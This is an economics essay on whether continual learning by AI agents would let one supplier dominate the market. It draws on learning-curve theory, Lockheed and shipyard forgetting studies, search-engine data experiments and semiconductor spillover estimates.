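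The entrant in the example wins because its ceiling is higher. If two firms have the same learning function and start with equally good products, the one with more experience wins, and its advantage grows in every period. The scenario in the argument about AI agents is close to this, because the leader's rivals use much the same methods. But a rival that had a better way of learning from each job could catch up despite having done far fewer jobs, if investors were willing to fund its losses. The model doesn't account for that last condition, since it puts no limit on how much a firm can borrow.

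Hagiu and Wright also consider a learning curve that stays flat until a firm has a minimum amount of data, then climbs to a ceiling. When both firms are still on the flat part, a discovery that moves them equally closer to the climb helps the leader, because its advantage arrives sooner. Once both are climbing, a discovery that moves them equally closer to the ceiling helps the firm behind. If AI agents are still on the flat part, a breakthrough in continual learning that every lab obtained at once could widen the leader's advantage before later progress narrowed it.

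### Who gets the benefit

In the basic model, the winning firm creates the most value for firms and customers together, so economists would call the outcome efficient. But customers may get little of the gain. In the patient version of the example, they always get a deal as good as buying a product worth 14 at cost. The entrant's product is eventually worth 16, but the entrant keeps the extra 2 as profit.

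The efficient result depends on firms being able to charge less than cost. If both products had to be free, everyone would choose the product worth 14 over the entrant's, worth 11, and with pooled learning the entrant's product would never improve. With customer-specific learning, a customer who looked far enough ahead might still choose the entrant's product, because their own use would improve it.

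That difference also affects profits. Hagiu and Wright find that the same firm wins under either kind of learning if everything else is equal, but that the winner generally earns more when learning is pooled. Take the impatient version of the example, in which the incumbent wins. With pooled learning, a single customer cannot make the entrant's product better by choosing it. The customer simply compares 14 with 11, so the incumbent charges 3 above cost in every period, a stream of profit worth 6 today. With customer-specific learning, a customer who chose the entrant would get a product worth about 25 in total, against 28 from the incumbent. The incumbent can keep only the difference, about 3.1. (In the patient version, the winning entrant earns 10.65 either way, because the losing incumbent has nothing left to learn.)

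This bears on Patel's prediction that labs will earn high margins from customers who can't easily leave. Companies that expect to be locked in can demand a lower price before they sign, and suppliers competing for them will give up some of their later profit to offer it. If customers think only about the current period, they lose that protection, and in Hagiu and Wright's model the supplier earns the same profit as with pooled learning. Patel expects large companies to recognize the lock-in, so they would probably ask for introductory discounts or for the right to take their agent's memory with them.

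The model is a poor guide to whether one firm will take the whole market, because its assumptions partly determine the answer. In the pooled-learning version, all customers have the same tastes, so the firm that offers the better deal in a given period gets all of them. Real customers differ, and a slightly worse firm usually keeps some business. The customer-specific version treats each customer's history with each firm separately, so customers who began with different suppliers can stay with them indefinitely, as the hospitals did.

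### When agents learn in both ways

Most useful agents would probably learn in both ways. The furniture maker's agent would share the tax lesson and keep the finance director's preference to itself. Hagiu and Wright show that this combination can keep customers with a worse supplier even when they all know a better one exists.

Suppose two agents are free and neither has learned anything yet. After one period in use, pooled learning adds 3 to the value of whichever agent everyone chooses. A customer who has used an agent for one period also gets 2 from what the agent has learned about them. The entrant's agent is better by 1 in every period, and the discount factor is 0.9. If all customers chose the entrant, each would gain 1 per period forever.

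Now suppose everybody expects everybody else to choose the incumbent. A customer who leaves for good gains 1 per period but misses the pooled learning, which is worth 3 per period from the second period on. A customer who tries the entrant for one period and then joins the others gains 1 once, but returns to an agent that is a period behind in knowing the customer. That costs 2, or 1.8 in today's money. Neither choice pays, so everyone stays with the worse product. To win against these expectations, the entrant has to be better by at least

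δ × the smaller of the two costs = 0.9 × 2 = 1.8

If either kind of learning were absent, this cutoff would be zero and the better product would win. With both, a well-known lab could keep its customers partly because people expect it to keep them. The price of zero matters because it stops the entrant from paying its first customers to join. An entrant with enough money might overcome this, but it would have to convince customers that others were joining too.

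Pooled learning alone can cause the same problem when a product keeps improving during a period the customer has already paid for. A company that signs a one-year contract for an agent that updates every day has to guess how many other companies will be teaching that agent during the year. The guess would hardly matter if the company could cancel each week.

### Whether one model can learn every job

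A firm can dominate all kinds of work through pooled learning only if lessons from one job help in others, or if it has the resources to learn every job separately. Patel's picture of one AI that learns every job in the economy relies mostly on the second possibility.

In November 2025, Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, disagreed with this picture on the Dwarkesh Podcast. He expected companies to settle into niches, as species do, and said that "competition loves specialization." One company might be best at some complicated kind of economic activity, while another was "really good at litigation." Patel objected that a human-like learner could learn both. Sutskever agreed that it could, but said that becoming superb at litigation would take a lot of computing power and experience, and that a second company would see the leader's investment and decide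 not to repeat it.

Hagiu and Wright's model supports Sutskever on this point. If each field has its own learning curve and the firms are otherwise alike, the niches would be stable, because a firm that leads in litigation keeps that market but has no advantage in accounting.

But the niches have to form first, and Patel asked why they would. If one company had the human-like learner a year before the others, it could put a copy into every job and start ahead in all of them. Sutskever called this "a valid argument" and replied only that he had a strong intuition that things would not go that way. His account explains why specialists would survive once they existed, but not why a company with a large enough head start would leave any niches for them.

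An essay by Pathways AI on the economics of agent swarms, or large groups of cooperating agents, offers a reason. It draws on the economist Friedrich Hayek's idea that much valuable knowledge is scarce and local, and belongs to the people who developed it in their work. AI companies now pay former investment bankers to write financial models for training data. The essay argues that such knowledge becomes outdated as soon as it leaves the workplace it came from. An agent has to work inside the bank to get current knowledge, and the bank decides whether anyone else may learn from it.

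The essay predicts that each company will combine what its own agents learn, so a chief executive's agent might draw on what agents in every department had learned. Security and privacy concerns would prevent companies from sharing this learning with each other. Consumers have less to protect and less bargaining power, so according to the essay, a lab could repeatedly send out copies of an agent, let each learn from its user, and merge them again. If that is right, and if merging works as well as the essay assumes, one supplier could gain an advantage in personal assistants from this pooled learning, while the market for business agents stayed divided.

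Learning about individual customers could still produce some general knowledge. One hospital's habits don't matter to another, but an agent that had joined a thousand hospitals might learn which questions to ask in its first week. It would then start each new job with an advantage over a new competitor's agent, without carrying over any hospital's secrets. The size of that advantage is one of the most important unknowns in the argument.

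Today's markets give a rough indication, though current models mostly don't learn on the job. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) studied business use of language models during 2025, mainly through OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to hundreds of models. No single model led in all kinds of work. Google's models led in just over half of the categories, and programmers long preferred Anthropic's.

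Within each category, however, use was highly concentrated. Programming, health and marketing each scored between 3,000 and 5,000 on the Herfindahl–Hirschman index. Translation scored close to 8,000, which is what a market with two suppliers would score if one had nearly 90 percent of use. The score for all categories together was much lower, and Demirer and colleagues describe the pattern as dominance within categories rather than across the whole market. This fits Sutskever's niches. It appeared without any continual learning, so agents that learned separately in each field could make it stronger. OpenRouter's customers are unusual, though, because they chose a service designed to make switching easy.

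### What happens when customers keep their data

Customers can block pooled learning by refusing to let a supplier train on their work, and several technology executives have urged them to. In July 2026 Satya Nadella warned that companies were "paying twice" for AI, first with money and then with the know-how in their prompts and corrections (Nolan, 2026, *Big Tech's top executives warn enterprises are giving away too much*). Alex Karp, who runs the data company Palantir, said that customers were privately "livid" about this. Nolan pointed out that both men sell products marketed as solutions to the problem.

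Patel expects suppliers to respond by offering discounts to customers who allow training and withholding their best models from the rest. A 2026 dispute over Anthropic's models gives some idea of how well withholding might work.

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 that summer, it required business customers to let it store their data for 30 days so that it could detect misuse spread over many sessions, such as cyberattacks. Anthropic wrote in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* that it had never trained on business customers' data without explicit permission and never would. Many customers still objected, particularly in regulated industries. Microsoft restricted its employees' use of the models, according to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*. Pathways AI wrote that most large companies went without Fable, although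 it was much more capable than what they were using.

In August OpenAI announced that it was testing a way to check for misuse without keeping customers' data, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). Within weeks Anthropic waived its storage rule for eligible customers until a system it had worked on with more than 100 customers was ready. That system keeps the records in the customer's own cloud storage, encrypted with the customer's keys. Anthropic kept the rule for other customers, and its software refuses their requests to the covered models if they have storage switched off.

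So a leading lab did withhold its best model over data, but it made substantial concessions within three months. Companies that wouldn't let a supplier hold their records for a month seem unlikely to let it train on them. But the storage rule did nothing to improve customers' agents. Under continual learning, a company that refused to allow training on its records could be left with an agent that never improved, while its competitors might agree. Customers could also turn to OpenAI's offer. If one supplier were already far ahead, they would lose much more by refusing.

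Customers could find subsidies harder to resist than threats. One customer's records make almost no difference to a model that learns from 100,000 customers, so a customer who sells its records for a discount gets the whole discount but contributes very little to the supplier's eventual dominance. Every customer can reason this way, and together they may create a supplier that can overcharge them all. Similarly, customers in Hagiu and Wright's model would sometimes do better if they agreed to support the losing firm for a while, but no single customer has a reason to start.

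That reasoning is weakest for knowledge that sets a company apart. If a law firm lets a shared model learn its negotiating methods, opponents may soon use them against the firm, and a discount would have to be very large to make up for that. The firm has much less reason to hide what its agent has learned about filing papers with a court. Suppliers would therefore find it easiest to pool lessons that many companies could learn for themselves, which a rival supplier could also pick up from its own customers.

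Another defense is to use several suppliers. The Free Press Journal's *You Can Never Offload Human Learning* reported Nadella's test, which is whether a company can replace a general-purpose model without losing the "company veteran" expertise in its own systems. A company can do this more easily if that expertise is kept in notes rather than trained weights. Pathways AI points out that Claude and ChatGPT can read the same written memory, whereas a company that trained both on its records would pay for the learning twice. It suggests this could keep companies using notes for longer, even if trained weights worked better.

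Data from Demirer and colleagues support this defense less than they first appear to. Among companies using Microsoft's Azure cloud, the share that used more than one model in a month rose from about 25 percent in mid-2023 to about 50 percent in mid-2025. But most of those companies still did over 90 percent of their work with a single model, which suggests they were mainly trying the others out. Azure also offered few widely used models except OpenAI's at the time, so many of these companies were probably using two models from the same supplier.

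Keeping the memory outside the model can also shift the lock-in from the model to the cloud provider. Nadella wants each company to build a "learning loop" of its own data, tests and records of which answers worked. Javaid Sofi argues in ProMarket that companies also need to be able to move this loop between cloud providers. Otherwise, a company could switch AI models freely and still be unable to leave Microsoft.

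Pathways AI predicts that the largest gains will go to big companies that use AI, not to the labs. A holding company that bought 50 accounting firms could have its agents learn from all of them without asking outside customers for permission. An AI lab could buy the firms itself, but according to the essay, existing companies are better placed because they already own the knowledge. On this view, pooled learning would produce dominant accounting firms or insurers, each able to choose among several AI suppliers.

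## How quickly the gains from experience shrink

Even if customers let a supplier pool everything its agents learn, having the most agents helps only if they still learn something from the next million jobs. Patel doubted they would. Engineers and economists have studied this question in factories since the 1930s, and more recently in search engines and online shops.

### The learning curve

In 1936 the engineer T. P. Wright observed that an aircraft factory used less labor, material and overhead per plane the more planes it had already built. Benkard, in *Learning and Forgetting*, credits Wright's estimates with making the "20 percent learning curve" widely accepted among engineers. On this curve, the cost of building one more plane falls by 20 percent each time total past production doubles. The formula is

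cost = a × n^(−b)

where n is the number of planes built so far, a is the cost of the first one, and b sets how steeply the cost falls. A fall of 20 percent leaves 80 percent of the cost, so

2^(−b) = 0.8

b = −log(0.8) / log(2) ≈ 0.32

RAND's *An Airframe Production Function* calls this the "Minus One-third Curve", which fits, since b is close to one third.

No AI company appears to have published a value of b for its agents, so this example uses the aircraft rate. Suppose a supplier's agents have done 1 million tasks, and each completed task costs $10, including failed attempts and the time people spend fixing mistakes. After another million tasks, the cost falls to $8. By 64 million tasks it is $2.62, and the supplier needs another 64 million to cut it by another 52 cents.

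Suppose a leader has done 4 million tasks and a follower 1 million. Two doublings separate them, so the leader's cost is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64 percent, of the follower's. How that gap changes depends on who gets the new work.

| | Leader's total tasks | Follower's total tasks | Leader's cost | Follower's cost | Leader's cost relative to follower's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 4 million | 1 million | $6.40 | $10.00 | 64% |
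| Each does 12 million more | 16 million | 13 million | $4.10 | $4.38 | 94% |
| Leader does 48 million more, follower 12 million | 52 million | 13 million | $2.80 | $4.38 | 64% |
| Leader does 120 million more, follower 12 million | 124 million | 13 million | $2.12 | $4.38 | 48% |

If both firms do the same amount of new work, the follower nearly catches up, even though it is still 3 million tasks behind. Catching up would be fairly cheap. If the follower charged what each task cost the leader, it would lose about $10 million over the 12 million tasks, more than half of it on the first 3 million. The hard part would be persuading customers to give it as much work as they give the leader.

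If customers keep giving the leader four times as much work, its cost stays at 64 percent of the follower's. In dollars, the gap shrinks from $3.60 a task to $1.58 as both costs fall. Even then, the leader could charge $4 a task, which is less than the follower's cost, and make $1.20 on each. The leader can keep this advantage with a constant share of the work, although it needs a growing share to pull further ahead. Diminishing returns alone therefore don't defeat the argument that learning agents would produce a winner-take-all market.

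The follower does better if experience can't reduce some of the cost. Suppose $3 of the original $10 pays for computing power that is needed however experienced the agent is, and only the other $7 follows the learning curve. The leader's cost then starts at 75 percent of the follower's, but it is 88 percent by the time the follower has done 100 million tasks and the leader 400 million. The cost advantage shrinks even though the leader has always done four times as many tasks. Premise 3 therefore depends mostly on how much of an agent's cost, or of its remaining mistakes, experience can still remove.

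Smart thermostats run out of things to learn very quickly. Hagiu and Wright (2021), in *Is knowledge power?*, think this helps explain why Nest, the first company to make one, now has serious competition from Ecobee and Honeywell.

### Learning and forgetting in factories

Measured gains from experience range from a few percent, in some tasks that people do alone, to tenfold, in group work such as assembling airframes (Jovanovic, 1995). Part of these gains comes from investment rather than experience. When a factory starts making something new, the company trains workers, assigns extra engineers and gets new equipment running, and these investments have a lasting effect on productivity. Jovanovic still concludes that learning by doing matters a lot.

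The same confusion would arise with AI agents. A supplier with more customers has more money for researchers and computing power, so its agents would probably improve faster than a rival's even if they learned nothing on the job. A plot of the agents' quality against their use would show a learning curve in either case.

Experience can also fade. Lockheed built 250 L-1011 TriStar airliners between 1970 and 1984, and it gave Benkard a record of the labor hours for each one. The hours fell steeply for about five years. Plane 112 took 226,000 hours, roughly a sixth of what the first plane took. Then the hours rose to a second peak at plane 181 in March 1980, an increase that a simple learning curve can't explain.

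Benkard's explanation is that Lockheed kept losing experience. Its output swung between 4 and 42 planes a year, and when output fell it laid off workers whom it often couldn't rehire. Union rules gave senior employees a claim on other people's jobs, so one opening could move as many as ten workers into new positions. Benkard estimates that only 61 percent of the company's experience at the start of a year was still useful at the end of it.

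Allowing for forgetting also raised the estimated learning rate. Labor hours appeared to fall by 18 percent with each doubling of past production when Benkard ignored forgetting, but by 36 percent per doubling when Benkard counted only the experience that survived. Benkard notes that uneven production makes it possible to see that Lockheed was both learning and forgetting quickly. In a factory with steady output, the data might fit a 20 percent learning rate with no forgetting just as well as a 25 percent rate with 5 percent forgetting. AI companies whose usage grows smoothly would have the same trouble distinguishing slower learning from faster learning offset by forgetting.

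Other economists doubt that Lockheed forgot so much. *Is forgetting a problem?* (Clement, 2011) describes research by Morris Kleiner, Jerry Nickelsburg and Adam Pilarski, two of whom had worked on costs at the aircraft maker McDonnell Douglas. They found that parts shortages, strikes and airlines' demands for spare parts from unfinished planes could explain rising costs on that company's MD-80. When they applied the same model to Lockheed's L-1011, forgetting played a much smaller role, but they had no records of Lockheed's parts shortages and used a substitute measure.

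Economists have had a similar dispute about American shipyards in the Second World War. Benkard reports that Argote, Beckman and Epple (1990) found evidence of forgetting there. Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, used primary records from the National Archives to account for changes in what the yards were building. Thompson's estimates of forgetting were much lower and "may well be zero." Benkard's figure of 39 percent a year is probably best treated as a high estimate from one unusually turbulent program.

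Lockheed's experience also carried over poorly to a new version of its own plane. The L-1011-500 had a shorter fuselage, two fewer doors and a different cargo layout, but the same workers built it on the same production line. Benkard estimates that only about 70 percent of what Lockheed had learned from the earlier version applied to the new one, and that the first L-1011-500 took about 25 percent more labor as a result.

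### What forgetting does to a lead

To include forgetting in the learning curve, replace total past work with useful experience, E. If a firm does q tasks a month and keeps a fraction δ of its old experience from one month to the next, then

next month's E = δ × E + q

For a firm that does the same amount of work every month, E settles at

E = q / (1 − δ)

Benkard estimates δ at 0.96, which makes E equal to 25 months of work. A firm with that δ never has more useful experience than this, however long it has been in business, so its costs stop falling.

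Two firms with the same δ end up with experience in proportion to their current output, because the (1 − δ) cancels in the ratio. New work would eventually outweigh old experience even without forgetting, but forgetting speeds this up. Suppose a leader has done 100 million tasks and now does 1 million a month, while a newcomer starts from nothing and does 4 million a month. The newcomer overtakes the leader in experience after about 33 months without forgetting, and after 21 months at Benkard's rate of forgetting.

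Forgetting therefore hurts a supplier that used to be the largest much more than one that still is. A supplier that always does four times as much work as its rival keeps a fourfold lead in useful experience. The rival can't build up a large stock of experience by working slowly for many years, because its early experience keeps losing value.

An AI agent's experience isn't lost through retirement or layoffs, and its supplier can keep records of every job for as long as customers allow. But that experience can go out of date when tax rules change or the accounting program the agent has learned to use is updated. It can also lose value when the supplier adopts a new model. The supplier could train the new model on the old records, but many of them would show how to avoid mistakes that the new model doesn't make.

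A new generation of models doesn't help followers catch up if it makes every firm lose the same share of its experience. If the leader and the follower in the first example each lost 30 percent, they would have 2.8 million and 0.7 million tasks' worth, and the leader's cost would still be 64 percent of the follower's. The follower gains if the new models start out better at the work. Suppose both firms keep their original experience of 4 million and 1 million tasks, and their new models add the equivalent of 5 million more. The leader then has 9 million and the follower 6 million, and the leader's cost is 88 percent of the follower's.

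### What extra user data is worth

Search engines offer one of the closest tests of pooled learning. When someone clicks on a result, the search engine can use that click to rank results for the next person who types the same thing. Google dominates the industry, with about 90 percent of the world market.

*How Important Are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?* (Klein, Kurmangaliyeva and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with Cliqz, a small search engine in Munich. In April 2020, Cliqz answered the same 5,000 queries using 12 different amounts of its click data, from 0.1 percent to all of it, without changing its algorithm. People then rated a sample of the results without knowing which search engine had produced them.

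For popular queries, more data stopped helping once Cliqz used about 20 percent of its data, and its results were about as good as Google's. For rare queries, its results were much worse than Google's and were still improving when it used all its data. Cliqz saw each of these queries about once a week, but together they made up 74 percent of the traffic. The experiment couldn't show whether Cliqz would have matched Google with enough data. Soon afterward, the company announced that it was closing.

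Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026) studied a much larger follower, Microsoft's Bing, in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*. They took 43,991 search terms that Bing had no record of in the previous year and tracked how often users clicked the top result as searches for each term accumulated. To separate Bing's learning from changes in users' behavior, they counted only improvements that came from Bing changing its top result.

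The click rate rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of searches, so each doubling added about the same amount. Going from 1 search to 5,000 raises the rate by an estimated 6.1 percentage points, or about half a point per doubling. If Bing had Google's data as well as its own, its data would double about three times, but its average click rate would rise only from 23.5 to 24.8 percent.

These results are consistent if the follower's size matters. Cliqz had so little data that more would still have greatly improved its results for most queries. Bing, with about 11 percent of the US desktop market that Allcott and colleagues modeled, already had enough that additional data helped much less. Likewise, an AI supplier with a tenth of the leader's work might have agents almost as good as the leader's, while a start-up with a thousandth of it would struggle.

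Allcott and colleagues also estimated that Google's data would add almost nothing to Bing's market share, partly because users hardly responded to quality. When the researchers reversed the order of Bing's results for some of the people they had paid to use it, Bing's share in that group fell by about 3 percentage points, too small a change to distinguish from chance. Familiarity mattered more. A third of the Google users who accepted money to use Bing for two weeks chose to keep using Bing afterward. Google's lead may therefore owe more to people never trying anything else than to what it learns from their clicks.

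Allcott and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates of the value of data are the weakest part of their research. The estimates come only from new search terms and rest on strong assumptions. Microsoft supplied the data, and one of the researchers has done litigation consulting for Google.

Sen (2024) and two co-authors studied a smaller search engine in China that used the market leader's software to help it suggest searches. The experiment covered more than 2.3 million users, some of whom got suggestions made without the leader's help. Klein and colleagues report that these users' click rate on suggestions was 4.6 percent lower. The leader's data helped, but the smaller company could manage without it.

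Other evidence suggests that these studies could understate the advantage of a firm that knows its customers well. In *Learning from Data and Network Effects*, Schäfer and Sapi (2020) found that Yahoo's results for a search term improved as more people searched for it, and improved faster when Yahoo had longer histories of those people's searches. In *Complementarities in learning from data*, Schäfer and Sapi (2023) warn that researchers who ignore this link could underestimate the benefits of scale. If the link holds for AI agents, customer-specific learning would make pooled learning more productive. For example, a supplier that knows a customer's business can tell whether a rejected invoice reflects a general mistake or one manager's habits.

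Retail forecasting gives a less favorable result for large suppliers. Bajari, Chernozhukov and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Big Data on Firm Performance*, used Amazon's sales data to separate two kinds of growth in data, which were a longer sales history for each product and a larger number of products. In theory, the relative error in a forecast should shrink in line with

1/√N + 1/√T

where N is the number of products and T is the number of periods for which each has been on sale. Quadrupling either one should halve its part of the error. In practice, a longer history improved the forecasts, with diminishing returns, but adding more products made almost no difference.

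If AI agents resemble Amazon's forecasts, a supplier would get better in a field by working in it for a long time, but would improve little there by working in many other fields. After controlling for the amount of data, Bajari and colleagues also found that Amazon's forecasts improved over time, which suggests that better models and technology helped. A rival can invest in those without having Amazon's customers.

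### Rare cases

People who expect experience to keep helping can reply that it matters most in cases that averages hide. An agent may learn the common parts of a job within weeks and then spend years encountering unusual problems one at a time. Clement quotes the economist Kenneth Arrow as writing, in a 1962 paper on learning, that repeating "essentially the same problem" brings sharply diminishing returns. That leaves open whether returns also diminish sharply when the problems keep changing.

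Suppose an agent has to see a problem 100 times before it can handle it reliably. If the problem comes up in one job out of 1,000, the agent needs 100,000 jobs. If it comes up in one out of a million, the agent needs 100 million. A supplier that has done 100 million jobs can handle both problems reliably, while one that has done 10 million can handle only the more common one. The gains from seeing the same problem again shrink, but there is always a rarer problem left to learn.

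Each rare problem matters little by itself, but a long job gives an agent many chances to meet one. If a job has 100 steps, and each step has a one in 1,000 chance of bringing up an unfamiliar problem, almost 10 percent of jobs will include at least one. The Cliqz experiment also supports this argument, since most of the company's traffic came from queries it hardly ever saw. At Bing, almost 39 percent of searches are for terms that users enter fewer than 100 times a year.

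Driverless cars are the standard example. Hagiu and Wright point out that a driver-assistance system might reach 90 percent accuracy after a moderate amount of driving, but need far more to reach 99 percent, let alone 99.99. A chart of its accuracy would look almost flat near the end. But the last fraction of a percent could be worth more than all the earlier gains, because it determines whether the car is safe enough to sell.

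If errors in driving follow the square-root rule that Bajari and colleagues take from theory, cutting them from 10 percent to 1 percent takes 100 times as much driving, and cutting them to 0.01 percent takes a million times as much. A company with four times its rival's mileage would make half as many errors. If the authorities approved cars only below a certain error rate, the first company could be selling rides while its rival was still paying test drivers.

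That would be a large advantage, but it could be temporary. The rival could reach the same error rate by driving the same distance, if its investors kept funding it for long enough. Once both companies were past the threshold, the leader would keep an advantage only if customers cared about the remaining difference. Passengers might care whether there was one crash in 10 million trips or one in 20 million, though they would have trouble noticing the difference themselves. Hardly anyone would care about a similar difference in film recommendations.

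Rare cases also tend to keep their value. A dust storm, one of Hagiu and Wright's examples, will look much the same to a car's sensors in ten years. A supplier that has collected thousands of unusual cases may therefore have an advantage that is slow to level off and slow to fade, which is the strongest argument for a lasting lead.

The leader's advantage is weaker where firms can learn about rare events without waiting for them. A developer that knows dust storms are dangerous can film or simulate them. In medicine, an agent that had seen a million patients would have met about ten people with a disease that affects one person in 100,000, while an agent that had seen 100,000 patients would have met about one. But doctors publish descriptions of unusual patients, and both agents could read them. The leader's experience would be most valuable for problems that nobody had thought to write about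 or look for.

### From one factory to millions of agents

A car plant may be a better guide to AI agents than an aircraft factory, partly because so much of an aircraft factory's skill is in its workers' heads. Levitt, List and Syverson (2013), in *Toward an Understanding of Learning by Doing*, used detailed production data from a major carmaker and found that the workers, though important to the learning, did not retain most of the knowledge. When the plant added a second shift, that shift started near the level the first had reached. Most of the knowledge was apparently in the plant's equipment and procedures.

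Copies of an AI model would take this further, since a supplier could add the equivalent of a thousand new shifts in an afternoon. But working in parallel also wastes experience. Lockheed's workers could use what they learned on one plane when they built the next. If 10,000 copies of an agent all make the same mistake before the supplier updates the model, the supplier learns little more from it than it would from one copy's mistake. A supplier with ten times as many agents would get much less than ten times the benefit unless it also updated more often or gave its agents more varied work. Cursor's five-hour updates reduce this problem for a product with simple feedback, but such frequent updates would do little for an agent whose results take a year to come in.

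A further difficulty is that an AI supplier's total experience covers many kinds of work. Suppose a general supplier has done 100 million tasks, divided equally among 1,000 kinds of work, while a specialist has done 1 million tasks of one kind. If no experience carries over between kinds, the general supplier has only 100,000 relevant tasks, and at the aircraft learning rate the specialist's cost is 48 percent of the general supplier's. But if each task of another kind is worth just 1 percent as much as a task of the specialist's kind, the general supplier has the equivalent of about 1.1 million relevant tasks and is slightly ahead. Carryover too small for most studies to detect could therefore decide which supplier wins.

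An aircraft maker also tends to leave its production process alone. Executives told Benkard that even changes meant to improve efficiency could set production back, because they disrupted workers' routines. But AI companies replace their models every few months. In the example with 4 million and 1 million tasks, a follower whose new model cut its costs by 36 percent would erase the leader's advantage without doing any more tasks. As long as new models bring improvements of that size, and different companies take turns releasing the best one, experience from deployment has to be very valuable to decide the outcome.

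The value of additional experience remains unclear, because published results on AI agents don't show how quickly the gains shrink. Cursor has compared versions of its models before and after training on live use, but this measures only the gain from one round of training. *Continual Learning Bench* followed agents through only tens of problems. To measure how the gains shrink, a supplier could do what Cliqz did and train the same model on 1 percent, 10 percent and all of its deployment records, then test each version on common and rare jobs separately. The large labs have the records to do this and may already have done it privately.

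## How experience leaks to rivals

Learning something first helps a supplier only until its rivals know it too. They might learn it by doing similar work or from the leader. Economists call the second case a spillover, where knowledge one firm gains lowers costs or raises quality at another firm that hasn't fully paid for it. The argument's fourth premise holds only if spillovers are small.

### What a rival might copy

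After a year of processing invoices for the furniture maker and thousands of other companies, a supplier has four things a rival would want. The first is its method for turning accountants' corrections into lasting improvements. The second is its agents' skills, such as handling the accounting program's odd rounding of sales tax. The third is the raw records showing each invoice, what the agent did with it and what the accountant changed. The fourth is the information the furniture maker's agent holds about that company, such as the finance director's interest in shipping charges.

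The method for continual learning is the easiest thing to copy, because an engineer can explain it in an afternoon and competitors can guess much of it from the product. But copying it doesn't give a rival what the leader's agents have learned. If other labs soon copied continual learning, as Patel expected in December 2025, the leader would no longer be the only lab with it, but a follower whose agents had done a tenth as much work would still have only a tenth of the experience.

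Skills are harder to copy, though anyone who buys access to an agent can watch it work. A rival that sends it ordinary invoices will soon see how it handles sales tax. To copy how it handles a problem that comes up once in a million invoices, the rival has to already know about the problem or send a great many invoices.

Raw records are the hardest to copy in bulk, since using the agent doesn't reveal them. A rival would have to steal them, buy them or collect them from customers one at a time. Knowledge of one customer is useless to a rival until the rival tries to win that customer, who then has good reason to hand it over. Whether the customer can do so depends on where the supplier stored the knowledge.

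### Memory chips, ships and chemicals

The most detailed measurements of spillovers come from memory chips. A factory making a new chip may have to throw away 90 percent of its output at first, but less than 10 percent once it has enough experience. Irwin and Klenow (1994), in *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry*, used quarterly shipments by 32 firms between 1974 and 1992, covering seven generations of the standard memory chip. They modeled a firm's useful experience, E, as

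E = own output + α × output of other firms in its country + γ × output of firms elsewhere

Firms would learn only from their own production if α and γ were zero, and as much from a rival's chip as from their own if both were one. The estimates averaged 0.28 for α and 0.32 for γ, so a firm learned more than three times as much from making a chip as from a rival making one. The rival's country made no clear difference. Costs fell by about 20 percent with each doubling of experience.

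Small spillovers add up when there are many rivals. If a firm has made 10 million chips and its competitors have made 90 million, then at a spillover rate of 0.3 it gains as much experience from their output as from making 27 million chips itself, nearly three times what it has actually made. Irwin and Klenow found that most firms in the industry got more of their experience from other firms' production than from their own.

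The estimates don't show how the knowledge traveled. Industry lore credited engineers who changed jobs in Silicon Valley. But if job changes had been the main route, knowledge should have spread more easily within a country than across the Pacific, and the estimates don't show that it did. Firms in joint ventures didn't seem to learn more from each other than unconnected firms did, although the data were too imprecise to be sure.

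The estimates also have a weakness, because Irwin and Klenow had no cost data. They inferred costs from prices and market shares, using a model of how chipmakers compete. Allowing for a steady trend over time left most of the results unchanged, but it cut the estimated learning rate for one-megabit chips from about 18 percent to about 1 percent. Better equipment that every chipmaker could buy might also look like a spillover in these data.

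Thornton and Thompson (2001), in *Learning from Experience and Learning from Others*, studied American shipyards during the Second World War. They found that one yard's experience had little effect on another yard's productivity, but the combined experience of all the other yards may have raised a yard's productivity more than its own experience did. The yards were supplying a country at war, so they were probably more willing to share what they knew than AI labs are.

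In *The Learning Curve and Pricing in the Chemical Processing Industries*, Lieberman (1984) studied 37 products and found that learning followed the whole industry's accumulated output and investment, not time. This counts against the idea that costs fall simply because technology improves everywhere. But we can't tell from industry totals how much each firm learned from its rivals.

Knowledge also takes time to leak. In a 1985 study of 100 American firms, the economist Edwin Mansfield found that rivals generally knew about a firm's decision to develop something within 12 to 18 months, and knew in detail how a new product or process worked within about a year. A generation of memory chips lasted three to five years, so a firm that found out after a year could still use the knowledge for most of the generation. AI models change much faster. In *Concentrating Intelligence*, Korinek and Vipra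 (2024) counted seven updates to OpenAI's GPT-4 in less than 20 months, or about one every three months. A rival who learned the details of each version a year late would always be about four versions behind.

Old knowledge matters little if it soon becomes useless to the leader too. Irwin and Klenow found that experience with one generation of chips noticeably lowered costs in the next in only two of seven cases. When the industry moved to 64-kilobit chips, seven firms entered successfully without having made the previous generation, and five left. By contrast, Benkard found that Lockheed kept most of its experience when it changed its airliner. An AI supplier that can retrain each new model on old records is probably more like Lockheed than the chipmakers.

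### How spillovers limit a lead

In 1985, Pankaj Ghemawat and Michael Spence examined how firms compete when they learn partly from each other. Such spillovers shrink the larger producer's cost advantage. They also give that producer less reason to expand in order to learn, because its rivals get some of the benefit.

In the earlier example of two AI suppliers, the leader has done 4 million tasks and the follower 1 million, and cost falls by 20 percent with each doubling of experience. If a rival's task is worth θ times as much to a supplier as one of its own, the follower's useful experience is 1 + 4θ million tasks and the leader's is 4 + θ million.

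| θ | Leader's cost per task | Follower's cost per task | Leader's cost relative to follower's | Lowest that ratio can go, however large the leader gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $6.40 | $10.00 | 64% | No limit |
| 0.1 | $6.35 | $8.97 | 71% | 48% |
| 0.3 | $6.25 | $7.76 | 81% | 68% |
| 0.6 | $6.12 | $6.74 | 91% | 85% |
| 1 | $5.96 | $5.96 | 100% | 100% |

The last column matters most for the argument. Without spillovers, a leader that keeps growing faster than its rival can keep widening its cost advantage indefinitely. With spillovers of 0.3, about the level in memory chips, even a newcomer starts with 30 percent of the leader's experience, so the leader's cost can't fall below 68 percent of the newcomer's.

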